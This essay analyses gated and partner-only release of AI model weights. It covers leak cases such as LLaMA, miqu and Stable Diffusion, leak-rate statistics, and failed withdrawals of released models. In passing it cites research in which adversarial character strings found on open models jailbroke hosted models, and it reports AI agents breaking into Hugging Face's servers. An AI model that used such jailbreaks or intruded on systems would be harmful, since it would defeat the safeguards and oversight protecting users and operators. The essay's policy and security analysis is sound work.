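An employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the miqu file. A contract binds the customer, but the employee presumably cared less than the company did about its business with Mistral. The risk of a leak therefore depends on how many people can copy the file, which may be far more than the number of partners. Suppose that five customers each give 30 employees access to the weights, and that each employee has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking them. The chance of a leak is then about 14%. If each customer restricts the file to two administrators,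 it falls to about 1%.

The miqu leak is weak evidence about tightly guarded partners. Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", it was old, and it was probably not worth much trouble to protect. A cloud company that keeps a rival's best model on locked servers, with a handful of administrators and a log of every access, has much more to lose and far fewer people to watch. Miqu also became known because it leaked, while partners that keep their copies safe make no news, so this one case shows that partner-only access sometimes fails but not how often.

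## Four views on whether gated access is irreversible

The LLaMA and miqu leaks are compatible with four views of gated access. Some people hold that a developer loses control as soon as anyone else has the file, and others that gated weights leak but gating still slows their spread. One could also think that leaks do little harm, or that the developer's own security matters more than who receives a copy. These views rest on different factual claims, so evidence could in principle decide between them. However, most of the published arguments are about open release, and applying them to gated access often requires an inference that their authors did not make.

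### Control ends with the first copy

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) treats a trained model as both information, a file that people can inspect, copy and pass on, and a tool that does useful work on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information, much as a keycard lets a visitor into only certain rooms of a building. Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, called this structured access and thought that hosting the model was the best way to provide it.

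In his account, a developer that hands over the information instead can't take it back later, and the recipients can pass it on. This applies to gated release as well as publication, because he considers a developer that shares a system with "a specific group of recipients" and has no guarantee that they will keep it to themselves.

Developers find it hard to forecast what a model will do in the world, so Shevlane worries that they cannot take back weights they have shared. A model's effects also depend on things that change after its release, such as what other tools exist and how many people want to misuse it. Suppose a developer gives ten laboratories the weights of a model that can do little harm by itself, and a year later somebody publishes software that makes such models good at hacking. The developer would have to ask all ten laboratories to stop using the weights, whereas if it had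 hosted the model, it could have switched off the dangerous capability the same afternoon.

Handing over less than the whole model doesn't seem to help. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a chatbot that its makers at Microsoft published without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because they worried about its offensive replies. Users could run the full model if they found a substitute for the code online, and otherwise could not use it at all. Shevlane concludes that there is no "sweet spot" at which a user knows enough to do only the beneficial things. Miqu fits this well, since Mistral's customers had only a quantised copy, and strangers could still run, retrain and merge it after it leaked.

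The argument also needs a claim about leaks. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expect leaks to be frequent, because weights usually take up less than 256 GB and people can share them without leaving a trace. They cite LLaMA as an example. They add that if the weights leak for a model whose code is already public, the public in effect has an open model. If they are right, giving weights to a limited group will often end in an open release.

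Seger and colleagues add a reason why repair works badly. People install ordinary software updates because they make the software work better for them. A safety update to a model usually removes an ability, so a user who wants that ability has good reason to keep the old version. The same must be true of anyone with a leaked copy.

Yet Seger and colleagues recommend gated downloads for some purposes. Auditors may need to fine-tune a model to test it, so they suggest letting identified groups download the weights for this, along with some research partners and companies building products. They say the developer should first look into each applicant's plans, past activities and funding. It should also keep a record of recipients, put a unique fingerprint in each copy where feasible, and give weights only to researchers whose work requires them.

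People who thought that sharing model weights with anyone amounted to publishing them would not recommend gated downloads. The paper has more than twenty authors, who don't necessarily endorse all of it, so the pessimism about leaks and the recommendation may come from different people. The two positions are also consistent if leaks are common when thousands of people have the weights but rare when only a few vetted groups do.

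Shevlane also allows for exceptions. He describes licence keys that expire, and encrypted weights that work properly only with a secret key stored in trusted hardware. Either might let a developer disable a copy on somebody else's machine. He expects such methods to be less secure than hosting and calls this kind of control "an uphill struggle".

The claim that any hand-over is irreversible therefore holds only if recipients also tend to lose control of the weights and nothing built into the file can prevent this. A partner that honestly deletes its copy on request is a counterexample.

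### A gate slows the spread

Solaiman accepts that some people get round gates but draws a milder conclusion, since gates still stop others. On her gradient, each move towards openness makes a model easier for outsiders to audit and harder for the developer to control. Gating adjusts that trade-off, but it also leaves the developer deciding who gets access, which adds to the concentration of power that open release is supposed to reduce.

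The idea that gated access provides time extends Solaiman's point about staged release. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019 and used the time to study possible harms, partly with outside researchers. Solaiman notes that such research, when substantial, generally takes several weeks and sometimes months or years.

By that measure the best-known attempts have done badly, since LLaMA and Stable Diffusion both leaked within two weeks. Miqu may have stayed private for months, long enough to learn something if anyone was trying to.

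Delay is more useful when public models are catching up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If a gate held for a year, a leaked model would often give its new holders little they couldn't soon get elsewhere. The leak would still be irreversible, but it would matter less. Özcan and colleagues do not make this argument. Epoch expected the gap to narrow, which would shorten both the time a gate must hold and the time defenders have to prepare.

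Özcan and colleagues propose a system of tiers in which most models could stay open. When a frontier model exceeds an agreed safety threshold but has clear scientific value, its developer would let only credentialed researchers download the weights. They base this on dbGaP, an American archive of genetic and health data, and the UK Biobank, which check applicants and hold them to security standards. Researchers who don't need to download the weights could use the model in an isolated environment called a sandbox. There may be no safe tier above some level of capability, and they write, "If a model cannot be released safely, it must not be released at all."

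The comparison with biomedical archives shows that an institution can vet large numbers of researchers and set rules for them, but it makes gated release of model weights look more secure than it is. Far fewer hobbyists want a leaked genome archive than wanted LLaMA, whose weights were posted on 4chan. An approved researcher can also copy health data as easily as model weights, and the archive can't recall the copy. Such a system reduces leaks and keeps a record of who could have caused them.

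Whether that is enough depends on the model. If a well-run gate has a 5% chance of failing each year, the chance of a leak over five years is about 23%. A developer might accept this for a model whose leak would only embarrass the developer, but not for one that could help somebody start an epidemic. Özcan and colleagues would use verified downloads for models that are too risky to publish, whose leaks would do the most damage. Their verified-download tier therefore depends on the claim that careful vetting keeps weights private for years.

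### Leaks do little harm and openness pays

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at much lower cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The industry replied with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with steering the letter and counts 235 signatories as of 2 August.

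The first version, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta and Mistral. Their signatures are modest evidence that neither company regards its leak as a disaster, though both publish weights on purpose and would have had reason to sign anyway.

The signatories cite the history of open-source software, which began as a challenge to the belief that companies had to keep tight control of their code and now supports most of the internet. On safety, they argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", and that relying on a few of them means a single failure does great damage. They also argue that open weights let many researchers look for vulnerabilities and develop safeguards.

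CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that the signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They argue that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of comparable ability.

One recent case supports them, as it suggests that hosted access can fail legitimate users at a bad moment. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, safeguards on closed models such as Claude Opus blocked the reverse engineering by Hugging Face's investigators as a suspected attack. The investigators used open-weight models instead.

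The case is weaker evidence that the weights have to be public, since a hosted service that recognised vetted defenders could have met the same need. The Next Web describes one such service, Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives vetted organisations early use of the company's cyber models. The site calls this gated access, but the organisations never receive the weights, so it is hosted access for a restricted list of users.

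The letter urges the US government not to restrict weights that anyone may download. Its argument applies to gated access only by inference. If open release does more good than harm, then a leak is an unplanned and poorly documented version of something useful, and a rule requiring developers to agree before each hand-over would hold back benefits to prevent a small harm.

Others claim that the harm has been small. Shawn Presser and Christopher Manning both played down the danger of LLaMA in 2023, but they were judging the models of that time.

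Companies on every side have commercial interests. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* reported that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Shepard (2026), writing in Fortune, noted that wider use of open models would help companies like Nvidia sell more chips. But OpenAI and Google, which do sell closed models, signed later. Anthropic, the most prominent company not to sign, sells hosted models and competes with open ones. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese open-model company 01.AI, found the list of non-signatories much more interesting than the list of signatories.

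Anthropic replied on 27 July with a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever called for a ban on open weights and described open models without dangerous capabilities as a public good. He also agreed with the letter that they help competition and give customers more control. But he wrote that released weights "cannot be withdrawn". He rejected the idea that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely.

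Amodei's example was that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defending a population would take years, even at the pace of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped Covid vaccines into use. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

Seger and colleagues draw a reason to share his doubts from earlier work by Shevlane and Allan Dafoe. Publishing a flaw in ordinary software usually helps defenders, because attackers would probably have found it anyway, and a patch is quick to write and reaches users automatically. Models are harder to fix. Developers often can't tell why a model misbehaves, their fixes tend to be partial, and some misuse can be reduced only by changing things outside the model. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded tentatively that publication will favour attackers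 as models become more capable. By their reasoning, though, publication adds little if attackers would have had the capability anyway.

Amodei described another danger that does not require a leak. He suggested that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army and the Ministry of State Security. He was arguing that the debate about open weights misses his main concern, but his example is also a case of partner-only access in which neither partner leaks the weights. Preventing leaks does not protect against harm by the recipients themselves.

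The relaxed view of leaks thus depends on leaked weights having a small marginal risk that stays small as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues use "marginal risk" to mean the harm that people could do with a model beyond what they could do without it.

### The line lies at security

Weights can also leak without anyone handing them over. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, raised the theft of model weights in letters that Reuters reported around 1 October 2026. Someone can worry about theft without having a view on gated access, but the worry suggests an argument about where the line between reversible and irreversible release lies.

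A developer that shares its weights with nobody still keeps them on computers that some employees can reach. If a competent thief can break into those computers, the developer never had complete control, and an irreversible leak is possible as soon as training ends. What matters most is then how well each holder protects the file. A copy on a well-guarded partner's servers might add less risk than a careless developer's own storage.

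Other writers have made parts of this argument. Signatories of the July letter point out that outsiders can breach closed models. Shevlane's structured access relies on strong defences against theft from the developer's servers, because hosting a model is pointless if someone can steal the weights. The research institute RAND has since proposed five security levels for weights, which a rule could use to set the same standard for developers and partners.

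How much partner access adds to the risk of theft depends on the developer's own security, as some invented numbers show. Suppose that each of three partners has a 1% chance of losing the weights during the model's useful life. If thieves have a 20% chance of taking them from the developer, sharing raises the total risk from 20% to about 22%. If that chance is only 0.1%, sharing raises the total from 0.1% to about 3%, roughly thirty times as much. The better a developer's security, the larger the share of its total risk that comes from partners, so the argument for disregarding the hand-over is weakest for the companies that have worked hardest to prevent theft.

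Theft also has different consequences from a leak. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu posted the files publicly, and the developers knew within days. A government that stole a model would more likely keep the theft secret, so one capable adversary would have a copy and the developer would not know there was anything to recall.

The security argument can displace the concern about hand-overs only if theft from developers is at least about as likely as a leak by a recipient. The LLaMA and miqu cases don't support that, since both files came from people or organisations with permission to have them. But these cases are a poor sample, because skilled thieves, unlike leakers, don't publicise what they have taken.

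### Who else should have a say

Shevlane comes closest to proposing a joint decision. He imagines a shared platform that would host many developers' models, where experts would make standardised decisions about which capabilities to give to whom. This would help academic laboratories that can't afford to run a hosted service, and it would take some decisions away from companies with a commercial interest. But the experts would decide only who gets access to hosted models, not whether one company may give its weights to another.

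He also answers the complaint that hosted access concentrates power. Someone who downloads a model can use it as they please but has no say in how others use it. Only a shared institution can give people that say, and open release undermines the institution because its members can no longer enforce their decisions. A leak likewise makes any earlier collective decision about access hard to enforce.

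Seger and colleagues suggest that a body with members from several sectors decide which researchers get access to highly capable models, and they mention the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce as a candidate. The body's remit would cover gated downloads, but its purpose is to stop developers from favouring friendly researchers. It would choose among applicants and would not necessarily have the power to refuse them all.

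They also report that researchers with access to the weights of two open models, Vicuna and Llama 2, found strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same method worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. Rival developers therefore have a stake in each other's weights, because one company's release can weaken the safeguards on another's hosted service, and a leak could too.

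Özcan and colleagues want AI safety institutes to develop common thresholds for each developer to apply to its own models. They illustrate the need with two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher on a general index of capability. They admit that the index did not measure the same risks, so the comparison doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous. For the most capable models, they mention a "multilateral consensus among governments, safety institutes, and technical experts" that might support keeping the weights closed.

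Amodei favours mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and thinks the tests would have to be global, including China, to work. Governments would agree on the test, and a developer whose model passed could presumably release it without asking permission. Unless the rule counted private sharing as a release, it would not cover models shared only with partners.

The day after his post, 1,324 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. This call for collective action concerns the speed of research, which is a separate question from who may hold weights.

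### Four points in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about how often gated weights leak. Shevlane's warning about hand-overs is strongest if leaks are common, while Özcan and colleagues' tiers work only if vetting makes leaks rare.

Takedowns can't erase every copy of leaked weights, but if they deter casual users, gated access keeps some of its value even after a leak.

The parties also differ on whether a developer can make a partner's copy revocable, for instance with keys that expire or hardware the partner can't open. If these methods withstand a determined attacker, partner-only access could become nearly as reversible as hosting; otherwise, the developer still depends on its partners' honesty and competence.

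It also matters how much a leaked model adds to what people can already do. That may be very different for LLaMA in 2023 than for a model well ahead of everything public. If a leak adds almost nothing, others may not need a say in the decision to hand over the weights, even if the hand-over is strictly irreversible.

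## How often gated weights have leaked

Nobody knows how often recipients leak weights that a developer gave them in confidence. Developers rarely say who holds copies, and no public register exists, so any estimate has to rely on public accounts. These cover nine limited releases between 2019 and 2026 well enough to compare. Three leaked, including LLaMA and miqu, and users reported a leak of a fourth.

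### What belongs in the comparison

A release counts as a test of gating if the developer gave the weights themselves to a limited group and could turn applicants away. Llama 2 doesn't count because its application form no longer screened for research credentials.

Thefts should be counted separately from leaks by recipients. In October 2022 intruders broke into NovelAI, a company that sells AI tools for writing stories and making images, and copies of its image model soon circulated online. The intruders were not recipients, so the case reflects the company's security. A theft rate would also need a different denominator, the number of developers that keep weights on their own machines.

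Llama 3.1 405B appeared online in July 2024, a day before Meta published it, so the episode can't show whether a lasting restriction would have held. The source is not publicly known, but if an early-access partner posted the file, that would be some evidence that partners leak weights.

The count also excludes hosted previews, even when unauthorised people gain access. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model Claude Mythos* describes Anthropic's draft plans to offer the model to a small group of early customers through its API. TechYes' *Anthropic mythos unauthorized users access security* (2026) reports that an unauthorised group reached Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced the limited release. The group could use the model but apparently never had the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access.

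### GPT-2 and OPT-175B

OpenAI worked with four institutions during the nine-month staged release of GPT-2 in 2019, while it held back the largest version, which had 1.5 billion weights. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) lists them as Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin. OpenAI gave each partner the model under a non-commercial agreement, a secure interface for generating text, or both. A partner with only the interface never held the weights, so at most four partners had them.

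It is hard to tell which partners had the withheld weights. The Middlebury team fine-tuned GPT-2 on manifestos and speeches from four extremist ideologies, which normally requires the weights, but it could have used one of the smaller versions OpenAI had already published.

No leak of the largest GPT-2 seems to have come to light. Students at Brown University trained and published their own version, partly to show that it could be done. A partner's employee who wanted the public to have such a model therefore had less and less reason to break the agreement.

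Meta gated a much larger model in May 2022, nine months before LLaMA. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of language models built to match GPT-3. Meta published the versions with up to 66 billion weights and offered the largest, OPT-175B, on request to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. Meta AI says in *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* that it made the licence non-commercial to prevent misuse.

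Meta AI's *Applications of Meta's OPT-175B* (2022) gives the best available figures on any gated release. By 26 July, more than 4,500 individuals and institutions had asked for access and Meta had approved 668 "entities", or about 15%, though some of the other requests may still have been pending. The approved entities were in 49 countries and included about 300 universities and 80 industry laboratories. Meta gave priority to applicants who linked to earlier publications, wrote from a matching institutional email address and described their plans in detail. Staff checked each request by hand before sending a download link.

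OPT-175B apparently never leaked. This may be because Meta seems to have vetted applicants more thoroughly than it later did for LLaMA, but few outsiders could have used a leaked copy. The model takes up 350 GB at 16 bits per weight, so running it would have required at least five of the 80 GB processors Meta trained it on. It performed about as well as GPT-3, which people could already use as a hosted service, and anyone content with a weaker model could download the 66-billion-weight version.

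### Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9

Stable Diffusion, an image generator, needed far less hardware and ran on consumer graphics cards with under 10 GB of memory, according to Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The company began a research stage on 10 August 2022, with Hugging Face hosting the weights for people with approved access, and promised a public release soon. 80 Level's *Developers of Stable Diffusion Release the AI's Code* reported that the developers limited the weights to academic research as a precaution against misuse. Just over a thousand researchers received access, according to ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*.

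The weights reached 4chan before the public release on 22 August. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, dates the incident to 17 August and records that users made pornographic images of celebrities. ActuIA, a French AI news site, also reports the leak and says users could switch off the filter meant to block such images. The leaker may not have been an approved researcher, because Stability AI built the model with people from Runway, LMU Munich and several volunteer groups, some of whom presumably also had the file.

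Stability AI used a gate again in June 2023 for SDXL 0.9, a larger successor. It asked researchers to apply through Hugging Face with an academic email address. It said the limited period was for collecting feedback, and planned an open release for mid-July, about three weeks later. The *SDXL 0.9 Research License Agreement* took effect when an applicant clicked "I Accept" or used the software. An academic address confirms that someone belongs to a university but is little help in predicting whether they will share a file. The model again ran on ordinary gaming hardware.

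Users of image-generation forums wrote about leaked copies of SDXL 0.9 before the open release. Forum posts are weaker evidence than a company statement or a press investigation, so this case belongs between the confirmed leaks and the releases with no known leak.

### AlphaFold 3 and the releases since

Google DeepMind has offered the weights of AlphaFold 3 only through gated access since November 2024. The model predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other biological molecules. Google DeepMind had at first offered it only through a web server, but scientists complained that they couldn't reproduce the results. According to Nature, quoted in Human Progress' *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, anyone could now download the code, but only scientists with an academic affiliation could get the weights, on request. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases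 AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024) describes somewhat wider terms, covering non-commercial work for universities, research institutes, journalists and government bodies.

Anyone who wants the weights of Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* must submit a request form. Google approves requests at its sole discretion and promises an answer within two to three working days. It also forbids anyone to use weights that did not come directly from Google. Universities seem to take this seriously. Monash University supplies the software on its computing cluster but requires users to obtain the weights themselves, so that they understand the legal limits. Boston University has the same arrangement.

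The rule requires a personal promise from each holder, but it also increases the number of copies, since one university may have dozens of holders. No public leak has come to light in nearly two years. Most people who want AlphaFold 3 are scientists, who can get it free within days by filling in a form, so they have little reason to look for a pirated copy. A drug company might have more reason, because the terms exclude it, but it probably wouldn't disclose that it had one.

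Two newer cases have little public documentation. Google's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use* covers a model that predicts the effects of DNA changes, and Google again decides which organisations receive the weights. The terms let users pass the material on under certain conditions, so a second-hand copy may be legitimate. OpenAI's 2025 delivery of o3 to Los Alamos National Laboratory is the only partner release of a leading language model whose recipient is publicly known in any detail.

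The list may be short for recent years because developers now prefer to release their strongest models as hosted previews. Anthropic did this with Mythos, and Mistral did it with its latest model before publishing the weights.

| Release | Recipients | Vetting | Time under restriction | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B, 2019 | At most four institutions | Negotiated agreements | Up to nine months | No public leak found | Solaiman and colleagues |
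| OPT-175B, 2022 | 668 entities by July 2022 | Staff checked each request | From May 2022, end unknown | No public leak found | Meta AI |
| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Just over 1,000 researchers | Academic use, on request | 12 days | Leaked | ETCentric; AI Incident Database |
| LLaMA, 2023 | About 4,000 researchers | Application form, apparently light checks | One week | Leaked | The New York Times; The Verge |
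| SDXL 0.9, 2023 | Number unpublished | Academic email address | About three weeks planned | Users reported a leak, unconfirmed | Stability AI, for the terms |
| miqu, by January 2024 | "A few selected customers" | Customer relationship | At most four months | Leaked | Mensch's post |
| AlphaFold 3, 2024 | Number unpublished | Form, non-commercial bodies only | Since November 2024 | No public leak found | Google DeepMind |
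| o3 at Los Alamos, 2025 | One laboratory | Government partner | Since about August 2025 | No public leak found | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| AlphaGenome | Organisations, number unpublished | Google's discretion | Start date not stated | No public leak found | Google |

### Why three in nine is not the leak rate

Three of the nine releases (33%) had confirmed leaks. Including SDXL 0.9 raises the share to 44%. Neither figure is a reliable basis for decisions, because the nine cases are a poor sample.

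As the miqu case illustrates, restricted releases tend to make news only when they leak, and this matters most for partner-only access. A developer that wants hundreds of applicants has to advertise, so few large gated releases of well-known models can have gone unnoticed, but a developer that gives weights to two customers need not tell anyone. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also run other developers' closed models on their own servers. None of these arrangements has led to a publicly known leak of weights, but the contracts are private and nobody outside knows how many staff could copy the weights. Counting these arrangements would lower the leak rate for partners, perhaps by a lot.

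Private copying, however, may mean that people outside the approved group have weights from more than three or four releases. "No public leak found" means that nobody has reported the weights in public. A researcher could still have passed them to a friend, or an employee could have sold them to a government.

A restricted release can also look secure only because the developer published the weights before anyone leaked them. OpenAI published GPT-2 after nine months, so nobody can say whether its partners would have kept it private for five years. If Stable Diffusion's leaker had waited a few more days, the research release would have counted as a success because the weights would already have been public.

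Hobbyists wanted the models that leaked, and could run Stable Diffusion, the smaller LLaMA models and the compressed miqu at home. Among the models that did not leak, OPT-175B needed a server, AlphaFold 3 interests specialists, and o3 sits on a classified network. GPT-2 is an exception because it was small enough for a home computer, but it had at most four recipients. The cases are few and the pattern was noticed only afterwards, so it is a suggestion rather than a finding. If it holds, a popular gated model that runs on cheap hardware is much more likely to leak than the average rate indicates.

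### The chance of at least one leak

The number of recipients affects the risk in a way that a simple formula can show. Let p be the chance that any one recipient leaks the weights, and n the number of recipients. Each recipient keeps the file private with probability 1 − p. If they act independently, all of them keep it private with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

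If each recipient independently has a 1% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% for 10 recipients, 63% for 100 and 99% for 500. When each recipient's chance of leaking is small, the overall risk depends almost entirely on the expected number of leakers, which is that chance multiplied by the number of recipients. Halving the number of recipients therefore reduces the risk about as much as halving the chance that each one leaks.

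Three releases in the table have published recipient counts in the hundreds or thousands, which allows a rough test of what p might be.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | OPT-175B (668) leaks | Stable Diffusion (1,000) leaks | LLaMA (4,000) leaks | Chance of the actual pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 10% | 33% | 3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 63% | 98% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 0.1% |

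The last column gives the chance that Stable Diffusion and LLaMA would leak and OPT-175B would not. A rate of about one in 1,000 fits best. One in 100 fits very badly, because at that rate OPT-175B's 668 recipients would almost certainly have included a leaker. If OPT-175B did not leak, that figure alone implies with 95% confidence that p is below about 0.45%. So 1% is probably too high for vetted researchers, but even a lower rate would leave a substantial risk of a leak in a release as wide as LLaMA's.

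This test ignores time. LLaMA's 4,000 recipients had the weights for a week at most, or about 77 recipient-years in total. If leaks came steadily at one per 77 recipient-years, OPT-175B's 668 recipients would have produced about nine in their first year, and the chance of none would have been about one in 6,000. Either the two groups behaved very differently or leaks do not come steadily, and both seem likely. OPT-175B was less tempting, and people inclined to post a model will often do so soon after receiving it. A developer whose model has not leaked in the first month may reasonably worry less, though a leak can come later, as with miqu.

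There are too few known cases of partner-only access to estimate a leak rate with any precision. If miqu had five recipients, GPT-2 four and o3 one, then one partner in ten leaked, or 10%. The standard 95% interval runs from about 0.3% to 45%, and it doesn't account for the cloud arrangements missing from the count. Individual partnerships without a leak are weak evidence of a low rate, because even if each of four partners had a 10% chance of leaking, none of them would leak about two times in three.

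### Where independence fails

The formula assumes that recipients leak independently and with equal probability, but real recipients share influences. The most important is the model itself. If it becomes famous, or the public feels entitled to it, every recipient comes under more pressure to leak it at the same time.

This can make the formula overestimate the chance of a leak for an average release and underestimate it for a popular one. For example, there might be two equally common kinds of model, each with 100 recipients. No recipient would leak the first kind, and each recipient of the second has a 2% chance of leaking it. The average p is then 1%, and the formula gives a 63% chance of a leak. The actual chance is zero for the first kind and 87% for the second, or about 43% overall.

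Differences between recipients of the same model have the opposite effect. If 99 of 100 recipients would never leak and one certainly will, the average p is again 1%, but a leak is certain. A developer therefore gains more from finding the one reckless applicant than from making reliable ones slightly more careful. The average p probably also rises as a programme grows. Meta dealt with the best-documented OPT-175B applications first, and the next 3,000 people on such a list will usually be harder to check than the first 600.

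The formula also needs the right unit. Meta counted "entities", some of them whole institutions, so more than 668 people may have been able to copy OPT-175B, which would make the chance of a leak per person lower than the test suggests. Many AlphaFold 3 holders keep their copies on university clusters they share with other holders, where one intrusion or careless administrator could expose every copy, so there are fewer independent chances of a leak than there are holders.

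### Records that would settle the rate

Better records could show how often gated weights leak without revealing the weights themselves. For each hand-over, someone would have to record the organisation, how many people there could copy the file, when access began and ended, and why it ended. Without the reason, a release that the developer opened to everyone after three weeks could count the same as one that stayed private for three years. Developers would have to register each hand-over when it happens, as medical researchers register trials before they know the results. Otherwise the register would consist mostly of leaks and miss the hand-overs that stayed private.

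Private copying is harder to record. Where partners keep weights on controlled servers, logs of who opened or copied the file would help detect it, and would show which partnerships with no reported leaks had actually prevented them. When researchers download the file to their own machines, a register could count only the leaks that become known.

The records would also need to be kept by someone recipients do not fear. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model. One argument for the board is that auditors might otherwise worry about losing access if they publish unflattering results. A recipient that has lost control of a copy has the same reason to keep quiet if it can report the loss only to the developer. The proposal does not give the board any record-keeping duties, but a board that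 chose the recipients would already have most of the list of recipients.

A register would need to cover about 300 partner-years without a leak to show with 95% confidence that a partner's annual chance of a leak is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. A developer with ten partners would take 30 years to accumulate 300 partner-years, while a group of developers with 300 partnerships between them could do so in one year.

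## What happens when a developer tries to withdraw weights

A developer that regrets a release or learns of a leak can try to remove the weights from the internet. Meta was slow to act against the main download script and Mistral never tried to remove its weights, so three public releases are a better test of whether removal works. Hugging Face blocked the model GPT-4chan in 2022, and Microsoft removed its language model WizardLM-2 in 2024 and its speech model VibeVoice in 2025.

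### GPT-4chan

Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher and YouTuber, made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an open model on more than 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) reports that he used it to run a chatbot that posted over 30,000 messages on the same board. He also uploaded the weights to Hugging Face in early June 2022.

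Hugging Face tried milder measures before it blocked the model. Three days after the upload, its chief executive, Clément Delangue, wrote in KCramer's thread *Decision to Post* that the model could stay if its page carried clear warnings and the company turned off the demo there. Users replied that the greater risk came from people who downloaded the weights and automated their posts. One said the model had already been downloaded over a thousand times. The company then rushed out a feature for gating models and applied it to this one, but soon stopped downloads altogether. In *Conditions for availability*, a staff member explained that Hugging Face couldn't identify a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only for research.

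All this took less than a week, but copies were already elsewhere. The Internet Archive's copy of Kilcher's *GPT-4chan Model* (2022) is dated 7 June, four days after the release, and users posted links to it in Hugging Face's own discussion threads. Kilcher had not wanted the block and asked whether he could link to another source from the model's page. Another user, pawelppppaolo, later uploaded the full 12.1 GB file to Hugging Face itself as *gpt4chan_model_float16*, and it was still there in October 2025.

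### WizardLM-2

Microsoft researchers announced WizardLM-2 on 15 April 2024 and claimed that it rivalled the leading closed models. Microsoft deleted it a few hours later. An employee told The Information that Microsoft's policies require a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024). In an apology posted on X the next day and reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months, did not know the new process well, and had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test.

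In the few hours before Microsoft deleted WizardLM 2, several people downloaded the files and uploaded them again to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could now remove the model from the internet. More than two years later, alpindale's copy of the largest version, *WizardLM 2 8x22B*, was still on Hugging Face, with 9,808 downloads in a month.

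Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2 because nobody had tested it. OctoAI, a company that ran models for customers, had added WizardLM-2 to its service just before the withdrawal. It kept the model there and had a testing firm called Vijil run 9,900 provocative prompts. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of them, compared with 89.46% for the Mixtral model that Microsoft had fine-tuned to make it. Both firms had commercial interests, and some published totals don't match their category scores, but the test gives no sign that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic. Copies would have spread just as fast if it had been.

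### VibeVoice

VibeVoice turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech by as many as four speakers. Microsoft published it on 25 August 2025 and the next day released the weights of a larger version with about 7 billion parameters. PyPI's *VibeVoice* (2025), a user's backup of the code, records that Microsoft deleted the larger model and the code on 4 September.

Microsoft said it had discovered people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe these uses, but its terms ruled out cloning a real person's voice without consent, an obvious use for such a model. In its first statement, quoted in the backup, Microsoft promised to keep the project closed until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible". It could not meet that condition while other people had the weights. In the current notice, in *VibeVoice* (2025), Microsoft omits the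 promise and says only that it removed the code.

Copies of the larger model stayed online. Hugging Face's *vibevoice-models* mirror credits a copy that a user uploaded on 4 September. In August 2026 Hugging Face's *VibeVoice-7B-hf* offered a version converted for the site's standard software, which made the withdrawn model easier to use than the original release. Microsoft still links to the smaller version's weights, so it withdrew only part of its release.

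### Closing a hosted model

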